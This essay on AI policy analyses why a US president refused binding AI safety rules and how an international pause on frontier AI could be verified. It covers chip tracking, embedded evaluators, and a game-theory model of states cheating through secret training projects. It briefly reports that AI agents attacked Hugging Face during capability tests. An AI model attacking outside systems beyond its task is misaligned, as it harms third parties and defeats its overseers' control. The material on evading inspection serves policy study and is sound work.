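Rivalry with China is the reason most likely to survive a change of president. Trump, Sacks and Cruz all used it, and Amodei accepts it too, since he limits his own slowdown to the size of the American lead. It is a good argument against a large unilateral slowdown, but Trump applied it to the whole package, including embedded evaluators, incident reports and a power to block a model that breaks into hospitals. It is a poor argument against those measures because they would reduce the lead only slightly.

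Doubts about the companies' motives would also outlast him. Any government would have to ask whether firms worth a trillion dollars or more want rules for the public's sake or their own, as officials in both parties did. These doubts are a reason to write the rules carefully and check the evidence independently, but they don't show that the danger is unreal, and Sacks and Palihapitiya offered no evidence that it is.

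The remaining reasons are largely Trump's own. He said that the feared events would not happen, that his own judgment was a sufficient guardrail, and that Amodei was a fraud. His administration had favoured light regulation since January 2025, when he revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight, and in June 2026 he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their models. A different president might have taken the same view of China and still signed a testing law. We can only guess how Kamala Harris or anyone else would have answered Amodei, but the senators who wanted the government to have the power to block models included Republicans who worry about China as much as Trump does.

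This makes the episode weaker support for premise 3 than it first appears. It shows that companies can ask for restraint and not get it, which is all the premise strictly needs. But one refusal by one unusual president, seven weeks before an election, can't show that governments generally refuse, let alone that they become more likely to refuse as the danger grows. If anything, the summer's alarm moved the US government slightly towards the companies' position. In June the government treated reviews as optional, and by the end of September the president had endorsed outside audits.

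### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups had done badly and pro-safety groups well. It concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

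The people who stopped legislation in September will lose much of their power to do so. Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Even if no bill passes, Congress could subpoena the test results and incident logs that outsiders have had to take on trust.

But Trump stays in office until January 2029 and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would need many Republican votes, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far. The most likely law in the next two years is therefore one he would sign. It might include mandatory testing and a power to block models, which he has already used without a statute, and it might well override state laws in exchange. A binding limit on speed is much less likely, since he has said plainly that he doesn't want to slow down. A moratorium is less likely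 still, because neither the companies nor the lawmakers who wrote the three bills have asked for one.

A serious incident could change this quickly. Schatz said in September that the Senate should return to Washington immediately if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, and a president who thinks he is the only guardrail can change policy within hours. But a government that waits for a catastrophe will have to choose its rules in a hurry, and it will have only the means of checking on the companies and China that it has built by then.

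## What it would take to keep a pause in force

A frightening incident could start a pause within days, but the reward for continuing development would remain after the fear faded. OpenAI started and ended both of its 2026 halts by itself, so it never had to prove to a rival that it had stopped. Companies or countries that paused together would have to prove to one another throughout the pause that they were still stopped, and each would need a reason to stay in even when leaving looked profitable.

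### What inspectors would have to see

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the UN's scientific advisers called computing power one of the most promising things to verify. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and again in the data centres that buy them. Chips could also report their own location, though anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report. Tracking chips from the factory looks more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because developers can increasingly split one training run across several sites, none of which stands out.

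Inspectors can't tell what chips are being used for just by counting them, since the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. Researchers have suggested that a data centre's operator could give inspectors a frozen copy of its model, which they would use to rerun a random sample of the centre's recorded work. If the recorded inputs produce the recorded outputs, the chips were doing what the operator said. A large training run would show up as computing that is missing from the records.

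Neither check would catch researchers who find a better training method in small experiments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a treaty led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research as well as the size of training runs. To enforce the restrictions on research, inspectors would have to interview staff, read experiment records and rely on whistleblowers. Someone would also have to test the models that companies keep for internal use, because the strongest model may never go on sale.

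| What to watch | Who could watch it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inspectors at factories and data centres | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Training runs | Inspectors with a data centre's records | Runs split over many small sites |
| Research staff | Evaluators inside the company, whistleblowers | Ideas that take few chips to test |
| Internal models | Evaluators with the same access as staff | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

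Within one country, a regulator or an auditor could do all of this. Two rival countries would probably need joint teams, since neither would trust the other's reports and both would worry about what the inspectors learned. Records that prove a company isn't training an AI model can also reveal how it trains its models. Inspectors would also have to notice hidden progress quickly, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a long delay can make pacing impossible.

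### The 2023 scheme in five steps

Alaga and Schuett designed coordinated pausing for companies and tied it to tests, which makes it a conditional pause that can happen more than once:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
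4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold.

The developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research, so the scheme goes further than most pauses. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher threshold for restarting than for stopping, with harder and more varied tests.

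August 2026 would have been a good test of the third step. Under the scheme, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have stopped work on similar models when OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Instead, Anthropic published a report that month concluding that it didn't need to pause. Even with an agreement, the companies could have argued about which models were similar, because Alaga and Schuett did not define similarity or set the danger threshold.

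The scheme would probably fail at the last step, when companies decide whether to resume. Developers whose own models had passed would want to restart before the one whose model had failed. If each company decided for itself, the first to resume would put pressure on the others. If they voted, they might violate antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett like the idea of a single auditor who tests everyone's models and gives permission to resume, but expect companies to hesitate to give one auditor so much power. A company could also break its contract and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett also warned that testing for dangerous behaviour can itself be dangerous, and three years later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests.

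### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could find out whether a team that says it is doing safety research is really improving capabilities, which chip inspectors can't do. Amodei wants evaluators to report incidents, check that a company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.

Anthropic has moved fairly quickly. Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership with the consulting firm, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and that SecureBio, another evaluator, was also involved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)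 reports that the METR team has six people, who have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can remove confidential details. METR may tell readers when Anthropic has done this and whether a finding depends on the removed material. METR used this right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Anthropic heavily redacted.

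METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepted that Anthropic's July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's access, and most outsiders have managed less.

But METR could not have stopped a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervision, which Amodei cited as a precedent, works because of three features missing from Anthropic's plan: the bank doesn't control the supervisor's pay, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and it can ultimately act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Anthropic wrote in September that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard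 for what evaluators should see.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay evaluators from a fund to which all the companies contribute, and let them block any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size. They admit that evaluators might not use this power. The Swiss financial supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used the strongest of its broad powers, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. An evaluator who could halt a training run that had already cost billions would feel similar pressure to wait for better evidence.

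They think the companies could grant this power by contract and let a law follow. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house examined its member banks and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. Expulsion would be a poor threat in a pause, though, because it would leave an AI company free to train, whereas a bank needed its membership.

### Plan A

A contract among American companies would not bind China. The most detailed proposal for a pause that covers both countries is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenarios Gan used, published in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a story about the next fourteen years, which the group offers as a recommendation and not a prediction:

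- **2029:** The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence and begin to regulate frontier AI jointly.
- **2035:** They pause frontier development when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, to give alignment research time to catch up.
- **2040:** They restart, and superintelligence follows. Without the agreement, the group's story has it arriving in 2030.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, summarises the terms of the pause. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and research is open to scrutiny. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short account of the proposal, inspectors would track 98.5% of chips, the necessary technology would take one to two years to develop, and about ten years would pass before anyone could assemble enough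 computing power that nobody could track.

The plan's best feature may be that the two countries spend six years inspecting each other before they have to rely on those inspections to hold a complete pause. A government that tried to start a pause in the middle of a crisis would not have had this practice.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons for the plan's end date: a permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within a few years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the more likely it would be that somebody secretly built superintelligence. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty" about them.

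Tracking 98.5% of chips could still leave enough for a secret project. In Gan's model, the trailing country's own research makes as much progress as about 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors failed to track could support a project of roughly that size if one government got hold of them all. That would be difficult, since the chips would presumably have many owners in many places, but a secret project needs far less than half the world's chips.

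Openness lets each side see what the other is working on, and Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports it in its title. But openness also gives better methods to anyone who plans to cheat. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread to the trailing country gives the leader almost three more months before that country can catch up, so publishing more would presumably leave the leader with less time.

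### Why secret projects get faster during a pause

Gan starts with a leader that pauses alone while a rival six months behind keeps going. The rival gets about 81% of its early progress by copying the leader's methods. As it closes the gap, it has less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

A leader that slows down without stopping can do harm. In Gan's example, making researchers use older models in their work, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68% if nobody else is racing. If a rival is racing, the same kind of rule raises the combined chance from 80% to 87%, because the delay comes late in development, when systems are most dangerous, and lets a rival with weaker safety research catch up. This is one reason to want an agreement before imposing strict limits at home.

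Suppose the two countries do agree to pause, and both obey. The capability gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips to serve their customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a secret project's potential speed would double each year. The trailing country would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it began a secret project on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later, and 5.7 months if it began after two years.

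The other country therefore has less and less time to notice and respond. Gan measures what this does to the agreement by giving each outcome a value:

- 2.5 for each country if both keep to the pause
- 1 for each if both race
- 3.2 for a country that cheats and gets away with it
- 0.6 for the country it deceives

If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, the other country restarts and both race again, which is worth 1 to the cheat instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time reaches about 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the pause. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to pay for more inspection to keep that chance at 32%.

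| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough inspection | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, and after 18.9 months the pause is worth less than that. At that point, a secret project would need 6.9 months to catch up. The pause fails because inspection has become too expensive, even though nobody has cheated and neither country has built a more capable model.

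Enough detection to deter cheating may also be too little to stop a government that tries it. With a 32% chance of detection, 68% of secret projects would still succeed. At the start of the pause, the most that either country would be willing to pay buys only about a 49% chance of detection. A government that cheated anyway, because it was overconfident or thought its own AI would be safer, would have slightly better than even odds of getting away with it.

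Gan chose the values and the cost of inspection without evidence, and he warns that the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as a rival overtakes it. In his example, a trailing country that cheats from the first day gets ahead for a while, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the next milestone first. Cheating is then worthwhile only if a brief lead is useful in itself, for instance in a cyberattack.

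### Conditions for an agreement to hold

An agreement holds in Gan's model while enough inspection to deter cheating costs each country less than it gains from the pause. The country that discovers a cheat must also have time to respond, and its threat to restart must be believable. Changing the example moves the date a lot:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
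|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes a month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The trailing country matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| The trailing country has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both countries. The last row is worrying because a country with the leader's computing power could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. If inspection cost half as much, the countries would need only about 3.5 months to respond, so they could begin a pause and hold it for a while.

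The most direct remedy is to keep new chips away from secret projects. Gan treats growth in computing power as given, but if a secret project got no new chips, the time it needed to catch up would no longer shrink as the pause went on. Catching up would also take longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes the project's computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Countries could limit chip production, though this would leave fewer chips for customers. They could also make sure every new chip goes to a data centre under inspection, which is close to what Plan A proposes.

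Those values imply less danger than the rest of his scenario, in which a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused than to join the race. The rival knows this, so the threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of inspection deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat believable, and the pause holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development instead carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth less and lasts only a few days.

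Fudenberg and Koh found that greater danger usually makes restraint easier to sustain. Gan's result gives some support to premise 1, but for a different reason. Extreme danger can leave an honest country with no response it would want to carry out. A punishment other than racing, such as cutting off chip supplies, might avoid this problem.

### How a pause would end

Countries are unlikely to commit fully to a pause if they don't know what would end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. Most of their exit clauses deal with a country that wants to leave early.

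Finke notes that some people see the lack of consensus on how a pause would end as a barrier to agreeing on one. A government that suspects the pause will never end has a reason to prepare to leave from the first day. And if the treaty lasts "until AI is safe", each government can announce that AI is safe when that suits it.

More precise conditions have drawbacks of their own. Finke rates several by how accurately they would track the danger, how easily countries could check them and how much freedom they would leave each country:

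| What would end or loosen the pause | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Freedom for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium |

If a pause were set to end on a fixed date, companies could spend the months before it getting ready to train at full speed. If it ended only after a period without incidents, somebody who wanted it to continue could deliberately cause one. It could instead end once there was enough progress on safety, which is what people care about most. But experts would have to agree on how much is enough, and companies would work to pass whatever test the experts chose, even if that didn't serve the test's purpose.

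Finke proposes a five-year pause that would postpone the hardest question, which is what conditions must be met before relaxing the pause. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the countries themselves would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the pause by two years or end it.

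A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could react if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Such clauses have a mixed history. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many countries still don't recognise its withdrawal. But a country that withdraws legally warns the others, unlike one that starts a secret project.

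Five years is much longer than any of the dates in Gan's example. Gan suggests scheduling an earlier restart as one way to cope. With his numbers, if everyone knows that the pause will end after two years, a secret project would have only about five months left at month 18.9 and would need almost seven to catch up, so it could narrow the gap but not overtake. The countries could then renew the pause, but computing power would have grown, so they would need better or cheaper inspection each time.

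The terms of a pause also have to cover what happens after development restarts. In Gan's model, a two-year pause followed by full-speed development leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If both countries finish separately, the chance is 79%, mostly because the trailing country's safety research is slower.

### Whether any pause could last four years

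Antra, the Anima Labs contributor quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, doubts that any of this would work, and estimates that rules against training would fail within three to four years, "likely less". The estimate is one person's judgement from a casual online conversation, but the reasons for it can be assessed separately.

Antra's first reason is that AI is profitable even in secret. This is true, and it is already built into Gan's model, where an undetected cheat does better than anyone else. A moderate chance of detection can still deter a government that would lose a valuable agreement if caught. It would not deter smugglers or small companies, which have no such agreement to lose, so countries would need to use ordinary criminal law against them. A company that wanted to make money from a secret model would also have to find customers who kept quiet.

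The second reason is that controls would scatter research into hidden markets. Antra thinks that the amount of untracked computing power is already huge and that the threat of regulation would immediately drive more of it underground. One commenter replied that nobody can hide a multi-gigawatt data centre. Another guessed that the ratio of trackable to untrackable computing power is about 100 to 1, close to the 66 to 1 implied by Plan A's 98.5%. Ordinary computers wouldn't make up for a lack of specialised chips either. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that a specialised chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs $40,000, and that slow connections and limited memory make a pool of small chips far less useful than its raw power suggests.

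The hidden-market argument is more convincing when applied to better methods. A commenter who shares antra's doubts argued that few people work on making training cheaper because they assume the leading companies will win anyway, and that a pause would give them a reason to try. At the rate Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If a frontier model took 100,000 chips to train when the pause began, matching it would take about 4,400 chips after three years and 1,600 after four. At $40,000 per chip, the chips' cost would fall from $4 billion to around $60 million after four years.

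That would only match the frozen frontier, and methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause. If the halving took sixteen months instead of eight, the project would still need 12,500 chips after four years. But the calculation makes antra's figure look reasonable for a pause that covers chips but not research. It also explains why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, which is the hardest part to verify.

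Third, antra expects politics to make restarting "virtually impossible", and thinks countries will cheat because they foresee this. Finke's design partly addresses this, because the pause would end after five years unless the members agreed to continue it. Biologists also restarted most of their genetic experiments within a year of the 1974 moratorium, though they had wanted to restart all along. The danger is that honest countries can't bring themselves to end the pause even after dishonest ones have left it.

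Antra adds that only one of these weaknesses has to be real for a pause to fail. A commenter objected that the weaknesses aren't independent, because a world serious enough to agree on a pause would also be more likely to inspect it properly and end it sensibly. The objection is fair, but it applies less to secret research, which even a determined inspector might miss.

Other estimates fall on both sides of antra's three to four years. Gan's example gives between 19 and 32 months for most of the versions that start well, while the account of Plan A allows about ten years before untrackable computing power becomes practical. These estimates measure different things, and none is based on experience, because no two countries have ever tried a verified AI pause. Still, they make it easier to decide to develop verification technology before a pause begins. If the technology takes one to two years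 to develop, most or all of Gan's 18.9 months could pass before anyone could properly check a pause that began without it. Governments can start now, without first agreeing on a pause or on how dangerous AI is.
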